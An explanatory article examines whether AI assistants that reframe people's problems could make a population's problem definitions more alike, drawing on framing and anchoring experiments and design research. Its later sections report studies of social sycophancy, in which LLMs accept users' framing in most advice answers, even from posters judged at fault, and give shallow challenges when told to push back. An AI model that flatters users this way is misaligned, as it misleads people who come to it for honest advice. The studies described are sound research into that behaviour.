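# Could AI assistants that reframe people's problems make everyone define their problems the same way?

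## What a problem frame is, and what would count as homogenization

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. People ask them for facts and finished work, but also bring them troubles and decisions they have only half worked out, such as a strained friendship, a job offer or a project that keeps stalling. A reply can change what the person takes the problem to be. Because a few assistants serve very large numbers of people, some researchers worry about homogenization, meaning that people across a whole population grow more alike.

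Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) extend that worry to problems in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, arguing that if one family of models keeps promoting a single style of reasoning, the resulting convergence "could constrain how problems are framed". They present this as a risk, and the studies they review mostly measure wording, opinions and ideas. Testing it requires a definition of a frame and a way to tell when a population has fewer of them.

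### The slow elevator

The usual illustration comes from management teaching. In *Are You Solving the Right Problems?*, Wedell-Wedellsborg (2017) asks the reader to imagine owning an office building whose tenants complain that the elevator is old and slow. Most people propose a new elevator, a stronger motor or a better control algorithm. Building managers propose mirrors beside the elevator doors, because people lose track of time when they look at themselves, and the complaints drop. The mirrors solve a different problem, that waiting is annoying, without making the elevator any faster.

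A problem frame is a view of what a problem is about, and it determines what counts as relevant and what would count as a solution. For example, a mirror does nothing to speed up a slow elevator, but if the problem is the experience of waiting, a mirror is a much cheaper fix than a new motor. Wedell-Wedellsborg adds a third possibility, that too many people want the elevator at the same time. Staggered lunch hours then become a solution, which someone thinking about motors might not consider.

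The idea has a longer history in design research. Donald Schön observed in 1983 that professionals rarely receive a finished problem. They choose which parts of a situation deserve attention, set the problem's boundaries, and make the situation coherent enough to say what is wrong and in which direction it should change. Kees Dorst later broke a frame into parts. A designer wants to achieve some value through a working principle, and has to find a thing that puts the principle to work. Designers often start out knowing only the value. Adopting a frame supplies the principle, on the bet that seeing the situation this way and acting on the principle will achieve the value. In the elevator case, the value is contented tenants, the principle is that people notice a wait less when they are occupied, and the thing is a mirror.

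Wedell-Wedellsborg argues that the first frame is "not necessarily wrong", since a new lift would probably work too, and that the idea of one real problem underneath may itself mislead. Homogenization would therefore mean that a population has fewer alternative frames, and counting how many people have found the correct one would not measure it. Design researchers also use the word "frame" both for a structure of beliefs in someone's head and for a statement on paper. An assistant's reply contains a frame only in the written sense, so a study that compares texts cannot establish whether the user comes to hold it.

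### Reframing, rewording and adding detail

To reframe is to replace or alter someone's problem frame. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) write that people often mistake reframing for rephrasing a problem or improving its description. Their experiment with designers found no gain in the quality of frames from LLM help. Digging deeper into the same problem is not reframing either. Wedell-Wedellsborg notes that managers who use the "5 Whys", a technique of asking why repeatedly to reach a root cause, often end up going further into the problem they had already defined.

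Adding detail to a goal is easy to confuse with reframing, because both change what the person is trying to do. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, treat a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of separately checkable requirements. In their example, the outcome is a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch. An assistant that suggests the rest stop changes the requirements but not the outcome, whereas one that asks whether the traveller would rather spend the day doing nothing proposes a different outcome. In the real conversations that Kim and colleagues analysed, LLMs rarely set the overall outcome and contributed far more to the small requirements, so counting both as reframing would greatly overstate how often LLMs reframe goals.

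Suppose a person asks an assistant, "How do I get my colleague to stop interrupting me?" The question already frames the problem as the colleague's behaviour and success as an end to the interruptions. If the assistant reworded it as a question about reducing interruptions from a coworker, the frame would stay the same.

It could also answer the question as asked, with a sentence to use in the moment ("I'd like to finish this point"), some advice on tone, and a plan for a private talk if the habit continues. This is framing acceptance, in which the assistant works within the user's assumptions without questioning them. The assistant might instead point out that nobody seems to chair these meetings and suggest that the trouble lies in how the group takes turns. This reframes the problem, so a speaking order now counts as a solution and the colleague may not need to change at all. Or the assistant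 might keep the aim and add conditions, for instance that the approach should not embarrass the colleague in front of a manager, should also work on video calls, and should include a way to check after a month whether things have improved. The person then has a more demanding version of their original goal.

These distinctions are not always this clear. "Without damaging the friendship" is a detail as long as the person still judges success by whether the interruptions stop. If saving the friendship becomes the goal, the problem has changed. A workable test is whether a complete solution to the old problem would still satisfy the person.

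A reframing can also leave a person's deeper aim unchanged. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021), in *To solve big issues like climate change*, retell the psychologist Robert Sternberg's story about an executive who loved his job, hated his boss, and went to a headhunter to find work elsewhere. After talking with his wife, who taught reframing, he went back and gave the headhunter his boss's name. The headhunter found the boss a new job, and the executive got the boss's old one. The executive wanted to get away from his boss throughout, and only the problem he gave the headhunter changed.

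Framing acceptance therefore does not by itself make people's problem definitions more alike. Users keep the frames they brought, including narrow and mistaken ones. Assistants that question a user's assumptions may serve that user better, but they could also push many users toward the same frame.

### Common shift, convergence and the single user

A common shift, in which many people change in the same direction, is different from convergence, in which they end up closer to one another. For example, suppose everyone with a colleague who interrupts them rates "my own part in this" on a seven-point scale, and each person's rating rises by one point after talking to an assistant. The average rises by one point, but the differences between people stay the same.

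Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found something close to this in an experiment on values. They had 200 US adults write advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each. For the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was prompted to help them reason but never to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text about it instead. Compared with the readers, those who talked to an LLM shifted 0.31 to 0.43 scale points towards personal interests and away from social obligations, a small to medium effect, and the shift was in nearly the same direction for all three LLMs. But people's value profiles did not converge on a common pattern, and their written advice did not become more alike.

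This is good evidence that a common shift can happen without convergence, but weaker evidence that no convergence took place. Rahman and colleagues note that, with 50 people in each group, a design that can detect a change in the average can still miss a change in the spread. They did detect one kind of narrowing. In the last round, participants who had used an LLM differed less in how sharply they ranked some values above others, though they still disagreed about which values came first. A value profile is also different from a problem frame, though it may influence which frames a person finds natural.

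Variety within one person's ideas can change separately from variety across people. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared people who generated ideas with ChatGPT and people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic prompts for artists. The ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike as a group, although each person's own set of ideas was about equally uniform with either tool. Each person's range can also shrink. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), the variety of each participant's ideas fell from round to round with LLM help and held steady or rose slightly without it.

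Individuals could easily come to consider more problem frames while the population as a whole considers fewer. Suppose many people each start with one frame and, after consulting an assistant, each weigh three. Each person now has a wider view, but if everyone is weighing the same three, the population may have fewer frames than before, and nobody in it would have noticed a loss. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) define homogenization as reduced diversity of meanings across users even when individual creativity improves. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also treats homogenization as similarity across users, and lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as what may become similar in their essays. The list doesn't include frames, and none of its items is a reliable substitute for them, since two people with different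 frames can write nearly identical emails to the same colleague.

### Four links

Assistants can homogenize problem definitions only if four conditions all hold. They must reframe problems rather than accept the user's frame or fill in details. The frames they introduce must be similar across users. People must adopt those frames, not just read them. And the adoption must last or recur, so that it adds up across a population.

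The study by Rahman and colleagues, in one setting, supports some of these links but not others. The LLMs' replies were alike. On a similarity score where 1 means the same direction of meaning, replies from the same LLM to different people averaged between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages people wrote themselves. Every conversation opened with the same scripted question about one of three dilemmas, which would raise the LLMs' scores. There was also evidence of uptake, because a participant's advice resembled the messages from their own conversation more than messages from someone else's conversation with the same LLM about the same dilemma. But there was little persistence. By the next task, which participants did without an LLM, the difference in values between the groups had almost disappeared.

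Assistants could still homogenize how people define problems even if the effect of each conversation fades. Someone who consults an assistant before every hard decision will be under its influence at each of those decisions. Sourati and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which models favour common patterns, people absorb those patterns into their own speech and writing, and that writing feeds back into public language.

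The values for each link also multiply, so moderate values can produce a small overall effect. If an assistant reframes problems in 40 per cent of conversations, offers the most popular frame in half of those, and half of the people who see that frame adopt it, then 10 people in 100 move to it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a striking figure for any one link may not mean a large overall effect.

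### Counting frames

Whether uptake increases or reduces variety depends on which frames people started with and which they move to, so we can't tell from the amount of uptake alone.

Suppose 100 people each have a colleague who interrupts them, and they frame the problem in five different ways, in groups of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The most common frame blames the colleague. This would fit two habits that Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann describe in people's unaided framing. People prefer problems that do not require them to change, and they tend to blame individuals while overlooking the system around them. Even without assistants, people's frames are not perfectly varied, so the fair comparison is with what people would have thought anyway.

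A simple measure is the effective number of frames, which ecologists use in the same form for species. Square each frame's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

effective number = 1 / (0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.225 ≈ 4.4

The 0.225 is the chance that two people picked at random (with the same person allowed to come up twice) hold the same frame. The effective number would be 5 if all five frames were equally common and 1 if everyone held the same frame.

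Suppose 20 of the 100 people adopt a frame from an assistant. They come from the five groups in proportion to group size, which leaves 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8 people with their original frames. Only the frame that the 20 receive varies.

| What the trouble is about | Before | All 20 take the most popular frame | The 20 spread evenly | All 20 take the rarest frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague is rude | 30 | 44 | 28 | 24 |
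| The person gives up the floor too easily | 25 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| The meetings have no order of speaking | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| The two of them are rivals | 15 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| The colleague has no other chance to be heard | 10 | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| Effective number of frames | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The same number of people adopting a suggested frame can reduce the variety of frames or increase it. In the last column, all 20 people received the same reframing, and variety still rose because that frame had been rare.

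If the assistant introduces a sixth frame that nobody held before, the result depends on how many people adopt it. The effective number of frames rises to 5.4 when 20 people adopt the new one, returns to its starting value at about 37, and drops to 2.5 at 60. A trial with modest uptake could therefore correctly report that an assistant widened the range of views, even though the same assistant would narrow it if most of the population used it.

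Counting the distinct frames would have missed all of this, since every column of the table has five. The same problem appears in real data from a programming experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026). People with and without LLM help used about the same number of distinct strategies, but on the algorithmic tasks those with help concentrated on a few dominant ones.

Another weakness of the effective number is that it depends on which frames someone decides to count as the same. Suppose a researcher counts "the colleague is rude" and "the colleague has no other chance to be heard" as one frame, a problem about the colleague. The population then starts with four frames, held by 40, 25, 20 and 15 people, and an effective number of 3.5. After all 20 people take up the frame that was rarest, the groups are 52, 20, 16 and 12, and the number is 2.9. The same changes in people's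 frames that increased variety with five categories therefore reduce it with four. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has no meaning until someone says which differences matter and to whom, and proposes that the people affected should make that choice. Researchers studying problem frames should at least draw up the categories before finding out which frames the assistant favours.

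## Experiments on framing and anchoring without an assistant

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists ran experiments that show how readily people adopt a frame someone else supplies. The experiments also give some idea of how people frame things on their own.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same options, described by the number of deaths. Under the sure programme 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that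 nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the sure programme.

Every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths. The wording sets the reference point, because people who read "saved" count lives gained from everyone being dead, while those who read "die" count lives lost from everyone being alive.

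The effect has replicated at about half its original size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, ran the problem with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, against 1.13 in the original. The gap varied between samples no more than expected by chance. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also finds a gap of about 0.60. In a test described in *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 41.0 per cent when they read about deaths. Workers who had seen the problem before showed the same effect as those who had not. If the wording never pushes anyone the opposite way, it changes the choice of about a third of people, and two thirds would choose the same option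 either way.

One objection is that the original wording says 200 people will be saved but leaves out the other 400, while it states both outcomes of the gamble. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that fixing this did not remove the effect. The paper extends findings from 2024 that challenge the usual explanations, so researchers are now more certain that the effect exists than they are about its cause.

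Giving everyone the same wording can make their choices more alike, but it doesn't always. If half a population reads each version and chooses as the Mechanical Turk workers did, the effective number of choices, calculated as for frames in the previous section, is 1.96 out of a possible 2. It falls to 1.63 if everyone reads about lives saved, but only to 1.94 if everyone reads about deaths, because people who read that version happen to split almost evenly.

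Framing that changes a choice on a questionnaire may also change little else. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 88,181 people in 47 countries, found no evidence that the framing affected how willing people were to follow safety guidelines.

The two groups in the disease problem also agreed about what the problem was: a disease, 600 lives and two programmes. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes closer to problem frames. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then choose in each:

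- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73 per cent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair. Combined, the popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is $10 better in either case, with a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined figures, all 86 chose the better pair. The first group could have combined the two decisions themselves, but they saw them separately and most didn't.

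### Anchors

Tversky and Kahneman showed that a starting number can pull an estimate towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then made their own estimates. The median was 25 for a group whose number was 10, and 45 for a group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

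People can also anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

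A shared anchor should, in principle, make people's estimates more alike as well as shift them. The essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman in which students estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. Without an anchor, the median estimate was 800 miles. Students who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median of 300, and those who considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500. These medians are close to what would happen if each student moved about 62 per cent of the way from their own guess to the anchor. If so, the differences among students with the same anchor would shrink to about 38 per cent of their former size. The two groups would end up far apart, however, so a mixture of anchors could widen the overall range of estimates.

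Klein and colleagues repeated four of the 1995 questions and found effects of 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, in the expected direction in every sample. These effects are larger than the original one, but they were calculated differently, so they don't show that anchoring is stronger. According to the LessWrong essay, the raw shifts were smaller in the replication. Klein and colleagues also told participants, truthfully, that the quantity was above or below the anchor, so it was reasonable for them to move towards the hint, even if they moved too far.

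It is less clear whether people anchor on numbers they know to be meaningless. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes two replications in which experimenters set the anchor with dice, and neither found an effect on how people valued goods. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a large average effect but weaker or absent effects for random numbers. However, *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that anchoring on valuations generally survives changes of procedure, participants and setting.

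This dispute matters less for assistants than it may seem, because few people would treat an assistant's suggestion as random, and the evidence for anchoring is strongest where the starting point looks informative. A bigger difficulty is applying findings about numerical estimates to problem frames. An estimate can move part of the way towards an anchor, but someone told that their trouble with a colleague is really about how meetings work might accept that, reject it or add it to what they already thought.

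### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments that Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011 came much closer to testing a problem frame. People read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison, then said what the city should do. One version called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, but both gave the same statistics. A little over 70 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with about 55 per cent of those who read about a virus. The virus readers were more inclined to look for causes and suggest social reform. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

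Gerard Steen and colleagues challenged this in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version of the report without either metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before they read it. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read, so the topic itself produced a shared shift. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed since their first studies, so the answer options needed retesting. With updated materials, they again found that the metaphor had an effect.

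The effect is probably real under some conditions, but small enough to disappear when the materials or public opinion change. The framing in these experiments was also minimal, sometimes a single word. An assistant that reframes a problem usually explains why the new view fits, and we can learn little from the dispute over metaphors about how much such an explicit argument would move people.

### Examples and briefs given to designers

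Design research is closer to the situation of a person with an open problem, because designers have to produce a solution instead of picking one from a list. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineers and engineering students design tasks and showed some of them a flawed example solution. Those who saw the example produced about as many designs as the others but tended to copy its features, including the flawed ones. This is design fixation, in which a designer stays close to a first idea or example without exploring alternatives. Rechkemmer, Makhlouf and colleagues (2017) note in *Examining the Effect of a Paradigm-Relatedness Problem-Framing Tool on Idea Generation* that both experienced designers and novices are susceptible to it. An example solution often implies a frame, so someone who starts from a picture of a faster elevator motor has probably accepted that speed is the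 problem.

In *An Exploratory Study of Problem Framing in Distributed Collaborative Design*, Cheng and colleagues (2018) asked nine people, including young people, educators and civic activists, to frame the problem of low turnout among young voters in as many ways as possible. The nine produced 40 different frames, about incentives, parents, schools, access to voting and more. The researchers then asked 245 Mechanical Turk workers for ideas, giving 209 of them one of the 40 frames and the other 36 only the original problem.

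Workers with a frame had more feasible ideas, but raters did not expect those ideas to do significantly more or less good. Frames that experts on voting had rated poorly led to less novel ideas than no frame. Frames that the same experts had rated highly made each worker's own ideas more alike than those of a worker without a frame, though the raters did not treat this as a fault. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether workers who shared a frame became more like one another, which is the comparison needed to test for homogenization. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because the group without frames had only 36 people and there were many separate comparisons.

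A narrower frame can lead to more original ideas. *Problem framing and cognitive style* (Silk, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people asked to improve a psychology department's lectures had more original ideas than people asked to improve its education in general.

Rewording a brief seems to have modest and uneven effects. Rechkemmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which some engineering students received problem statements that invited small improvements and others received statements that invited radical ideas. On average, the ideas moved in the intended direction, but many students shifted only slightly, some not at all, and some in the opposite direction.

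They then tried a stronger tool on 45 high school students, who had to design a way for inexperienced people to travel over snow. Each student produced five ideas, judged whether these were mostly incremental or mostly radical, and picked a set of prompts that pushed in the opposite direction, such as keeping to a tight budget or ignoring a constraint. The researchers would have given 73 per cent of the students the same set they chose, and all of those students shifted as predicted. But there was no control group, and students whose first ideas were unusually radical or incremental would probably have moved back towards the middle without the prompts.

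*Evaluating reframing in behavioural design* (Nielsen, Cash and colleagues, 2025) did include a control group. All the design-engineering students received a brief about the consequences of eating a lot of meat, and some also received a sequence of steps for reframing the problem, a set of prompting questions or both. All three kinds of help raised the quality of the students' designs. Quality meant how well a design reflected the behavioural side of the problem, so the rise also means that many students moved in the same direction. Someone who thought the meat problem was mainly about farming or prices might not see that as an improvement.

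### When people meet rival frames

Outside a laboratory, people often hear more than one account of a problem. Political scientists have studied this because parties compete to frame the same issue. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on opinions about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Participants read different sets of arguments, some from one side only and some from both. How persuasive people found a frame mattered more than how often they met it. Opposing frames that were similarly persuasive largely cancelled each other out, but a strong frame could still prevail over a weak one.

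In earlier work, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard competing frames from both sides of an issue tended to take the side that fitted their own values. Since people's values differ, that would keep their views varied. An assistant that offers several readings of a problem might therefore do less to make people define their problems the same way than one that offers a single reading, provided that the readings are about equally convincing. If one is much more convincing than the rest, most people may choose it anyway.

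In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The effect lasted longer in people who had thought carefully about the first message. So someone who takes a problem to an assistant and talks to a friend about it a week later may end up closer to the friend's view, unless the assistant made them think hard.

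### What people's own wording already leaves out

Assistants should be compared with real users, who don't see all sides of a problem. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how beliefs shape search terms, and how those terms shape what people come to believe.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. People's terms tended to lean towards what they already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 per cent said they had picked their term to confirm a belief.

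These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.34 means that prior belief accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in how the terms leaned, and one of 0.13 for less than 2 per cent. Most of the terms in the six-topic study did not lean either way, but searching for a leaning term can change what people believe. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 per cent of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks. Fixed ChatGPT answers to leaning questions also changed people's beliefs, so the effect is not limited to search engines.

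People therefore arrive with frames that already steer what they find. An assistant that answers a slanted question as asked preserves the slant, and one that broadens the question interferes with it. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, some people used their own search term for caffeine and others all used the same balanced one. People's earlier beliefs predicted their later ones less strongly in the balanced group, with a coefficient of 0.55 against 0.64 in the other group. Leung and Urminsky see this as a gain, because they want people to share an understanding of the facts. It is also a small step towards convergence, since people's final views depended less on where they had started. Few people would regret losing a disagreement that came from the search terms they happened to type, but a disagreement about whether caffeine is a health question or a question about sleep and work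 might be worth keeping.

### One frame, once, on somebody else's problem

Most of these experiments gave people a problem that was not their own, framed it once and recorded the answer within minutes. Someone with a difficult colleague knows the colleague, has probably thought about the trouble for weeks and will live with the result, so they may be harder to sway than a student reading about an imaginary disease. But an assistant, unlike a questionnaire, can fit a frame to the details the person gives, answer objections and do so again the following week. We can't tell from the experiments whether the person's resistance or the assistant's advantages matter more, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to how many users would adopt an assistant's frame. The food and drink studies are a partial exception, since people at least chose the topic.

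Many of the best-known results also rest on a single scenario. Monin and Oppenheimer made this criticism in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, in response to Klein and colleagues, and argued that researchers should use several versions of their materials. Running the disease problem in dozens of laboratories shows that its framing works, but not that a new description of a career decision or a failing friendship would work as well.

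The usual design also compares people who received one frame with people who received another, often without a group that received none. This comparison can measure how far apart two frames push people, but not whether either group ended up with less variety than it would have had unaided. Most of the experiments recorded a choice, an estimate or a belief, rather than how people defined the problem. Cheng and colleagues asked people how they would frame a problem, but used the answers as material for the experiment and never asked the 245 workers what they thought the problem was.

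## How often assistants reframe, and how alike their answers are

In the experiments on framing, researchers decided which frame each person saw. But an assistant may not offer a new frame, or it may offer different frames to different people. Researchers can check both by sending questions to LLMs and studying the answers, without involving users.

### The ELEPHANT benchmark

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, the most direct test of framing acceptance. (They are a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who collected frames for low voter turnout.) ELEPHANT is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions and scoring rules for comparing models. It measures sycophancy in personal advice, where no fact can settle whether the user is right.

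They started with 3,027 requests from earlier studies that had compared human and LLM advice. The requests concern matters such as relationships, loneliness and exhaustion, and each came with a human answer. Eight LLMs then answered the same requests. One of them, GPT-4o, also judged whether each answer, human or LLM, accepted the framing of the request, using a definition of framing acceptance and some examples. These yes-or-no judgments gave an acceptance rate for each model and one for people.

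To check the judge, three raters who knew the project labelled 150 answers for each behaviour in the benchmark. The judge agreed with the majority of raters at least 83 per cent of the time on every behaviour. Mistakes at that rate should matter little because the gap between LLMs and people was large. The LLMs accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of answers, compared with 60 per cent for people.

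Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, repeated the test with 11 models and found 88 per cent, again compared with 60 per cent for people. Scores ranged from about 76 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to about 96 per cent for one of the Mistral models, with GPT-5 at about 82 per cent. Scores were similar when other LLMs replaced GPT-4o as judge.

In one request, a longboarder wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. A person replied that the fear was normal and healthy, and that the rider should treat it as an ally. The person's reply reframes the problem, because perfect advice on becoming fearless would not solve the new problem.

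By the same figures, LLMs questioned the user's framing in about 12 per cent of answers, and people did so in 40 per cent. Reframing is probably rarer than that, since an answer can question an assumption without offering another view of the problem. The human rate may depend on who is answering. Cheng and colleagues warn that advice between strangers on Reddit, which supplied another part of their data, may differ from advice in close relationships.

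If assistants challenge only 12 people in 100, one round of advice can't narrow a population's frames much. In the earlier example, 100 people saw the trouble with an interrupting colleague in five ways, with an effective number of 4.4. If an assistant challenged 12 of them and persuaded all 12 to adopt the most popular frame, the effective number would fall to 4.0. Repeated conversations or more frequent challenges could lower it further.

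Another part of the benchmark suggests that assistants can prolong disagreements. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's side. On average, the LLMs accepted the framing of both sides in 76 per cent of conflicts. Two people in a dispute who consulted the same assistant would therefore usually both keep their own account of it.

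### Newer models and other ways of asking

Most of these tests accessed the models through an API, which programmers use. The public mostly uses apps, where companies can add their own instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared API and app responses from ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, so there was usually good reason to question the poster's framing.

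ChatGPT accepted the framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. Together with the odds ratio Klem and Peters report, this implies rates of roughly 93 per cent in the app and 63 per cent through the API. Gemini accepted it 4.5 points less often in the app, and DeepSeek's two rates were nearly the same. Klem and Peters had no human answers for comparison, and the companies have since released newer models. But the ChatGPT result suggests that tests through an API can understate how often assistants accept ordinary users' framing.

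Klem and Peters also submitted each post to each app three times, in separate conversations. The judge gave all three answers the same label for framing in 73.5 per cent of cases. In the rest, one person could have had their account questioned while another who sent the same post to the same app did not.

The way a person asks also affects the answer. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave the ELEPHANT requests to nine LLMs that anyone can download. Each request had eight versions that differed only in a short line about the user's confidence, feelings or wishes. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the answers more sycophantic, and asking for an independent judgment tended to make them less so. Even so, sycophancy scores on the 3,027 advice requests stayed high under most versions.

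Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* and found a similar sensitivity. When a user presented a wrong answer as a shared view ("we think"), average accuracy fell from about 57 to 28 per cent. The figure can't be applied to advice, because a wrong fact is easier to recognise than a doubtful way of framing a problem, but an assistant may be especially unlikely to challenge someone who writes to it as if to a partner.

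### Telling a model to challenge the user

Users and companies can ask for more challenge, but the LLMs in these tests responded badly. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues began each advice request with an instruction telling GPT-4o to avoid the behaviour they were measuring. Framing acceptance fell significantly, but when they read the answers, they found the challenges superficial and less helpful than the ones people made. If a user complains about a colleague who interrupts, an assistant might first ask whether the colleague means to, then give the usual tips for stopping interruptions. A judge that can only answer yes or no might count this as a challenge, although the answer still defines the problem as the user did.

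In the 2026 tests, Cheng and colleagues told models to challenge the framing only when appropriate. GPT-4o then accepted the framing in about 2 per cent of answers, and a large Llama model in almost none, compared with 60 per cent for people. Without the instruction, the models had questioned hardly anyone. An assistant that challenged nearly everyone would influence people's frames far more than an ordinary one, because it would also challenge those whose framing was reasonable.

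Asking GPT-4o to give two opposite perspectives brought its acceptance rate to about 51 per cent, much closer to the human rate. But Cheng and colleagues point out that users may not want two opposing views, especially on a sensitive subject. They also trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer responded to the framing as people had, but this did not lower its acceptance rate.

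### Stock phrases

Answers that stay within the user's framing can still sound alike. Cheng and colleagues counted word pairs and found "might help" in 18 per cent of LLM answers and 37 per cent of GPT-4o's. "Take time" appeared in 16 per cent of LLM answers, and some form of "sorry to hear" in 9 per cent. People used such phrases less often, though these are mostly habits of tone.

"Set boundaries" and "professional help" matter more because each phrase implies a view of what is wrong. The first suggests that the person has failed to make their limits clear, and the second suggests a condition that an expert should treat. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a person felt that everything their partner said was a lie. GPT-4o's suggestions included open communication and encouraging professional help. A human adviser told the person to end the relationship because the partner had been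 stealing their medication.

One example can't show how often LLMs recommend setting boundaries. Researchers could count these recommendations in answers from LLMs and people to many kinds of request. If LLMs recommended boundaries to people with very different problems, and human advisers did not, that would be good evidence that LLMs tend to frame different problems the same way.

### How alike different models are

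People use assistants from several companies, which would protect variety if the companies' models gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, covering more than 70 models and reporting 25 in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

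When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Two models from the Qwen family wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

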